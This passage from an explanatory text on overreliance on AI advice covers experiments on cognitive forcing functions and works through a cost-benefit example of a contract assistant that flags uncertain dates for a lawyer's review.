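The wider evidence is mixed too. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that a design made reliance more appropriate, five that it made reliance less appropriate, and six that it had no clear effect. Better information can also fail to improve decisions when people can't come up with a better answer themselves, as happened with the explanations matched to the model's confidence.

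### Making users think first

Some designs slow people down so that they think before accepting an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos called these cognitive forcing functions and tested three of them in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

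These designs reduced overreliance more than simply adding explanations to the AI's suggestions. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that relies on satisfaction scores might drop the most effective ones. The benefits were also greater for people who enjoy demanding thought.

Deciding first can also make people hold on to a wrong answer. In the first experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own, but only 36% of the time if they had been most confident. Keeping an answer because one feels sure of it helps only if people who feel sure are usually right.

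A delay also slows down every answer, including the right ones. Suppose a product makes users wait 30 seconds before each of 100 answers, and this helps them catch two errors they would have accepted. The delays add up to 50 minutes, or 25 minutes for each error caught. That is worthwhile for someone about to cancel a $20,000 contract, but not for the earlier spreadsheet user, who loses only five minutes to a wrong formula.

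### An example: the contract assistant

A product can limit such delays to the answers that need them. Suppose the team behind the contract assistant has expanded its test to 2,000 contracts, randomly sampled from customer uploads. The team reports results separately for simple and amended contracts, and the software flags a date when the assistant's confidence falls below a threshold the team chose in advance. The customer enters how much a missed cancellation date would cost.

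If the error rate for a group of answers is e, a wrong date costs L, and a check costs C and catches a share s of the errors, checking pays when

esL > C.

Suppose a lawyer charges $50 and catches every error. The last three columns show the average loss from leaving an answer unchecked.

| Type of contract | Wrong dates in the test | Error rate | Loss if a wrong date costs $500 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
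|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, not flagged | 3 of 1,440 | 0.2% | $1 | $4 | $42 |
| Simple, flagged | 10 of 160 | 6.3% | $31 | $125 | $1,250 |
| Amended, not flagged | 14 of 280 | 5.0% | $25 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Amended, flagged | 46 of 120 | 38.3% | $192 | $767 | $7,667 |

The assistant recommends a lawyer's check when the average loss from relying on its answer is above $50. If a wrong date would cost $500, only flagged dates in amended contracts need a check. If it would cost $2,000, every date does except unflagged ones in simple contracts. At $20,000, the average loss for those unflagged dates is still just under $50, based on three errors in 1,440. But that count is also compatible with an error rate of about 0.5%, which would mean an average loss of about $108, so a cautious team would recommend a check there too.

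For a flagged date, the customer sees the date, the clause it comes from and a short message, such as "About 1 in 16 answers like this one is wrong. We recommend a lawyer's check." Quoting the clause serves the same purpose as describing the puzzle piece, because it lets the customer compare the answer with the contract. Unflagged dates carry no warning, so a warning remains informative when it appears. The team also has a lawyer check a small random sample of unflagged dates, since the assistant may repeat an error with high confidence.

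In 1,600 simple contracts, 13 date errors would cost customers $2,000 each, or $26,000 in total, if no one checked. Checking every contract would cost $80,000. Checking only the 160 flagged dates would cost $8,000 in fees and leave three errors costing $6,000, for a total of $14,000. But if the flag were no better than chance, it would catch only about one of the 13 errors, and the total would be around $31,000, more than the cost of doing no checks.

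The saving also depends on what customers do. If they ignored half of the recommendations, without knowing which dates were wrong, the total would rise from $14,000 to $20,000. So the team should test the message on customers before release, using contracts whose dates it already knows. It should count how often customers accept right dates and how often they accept wrong ones.
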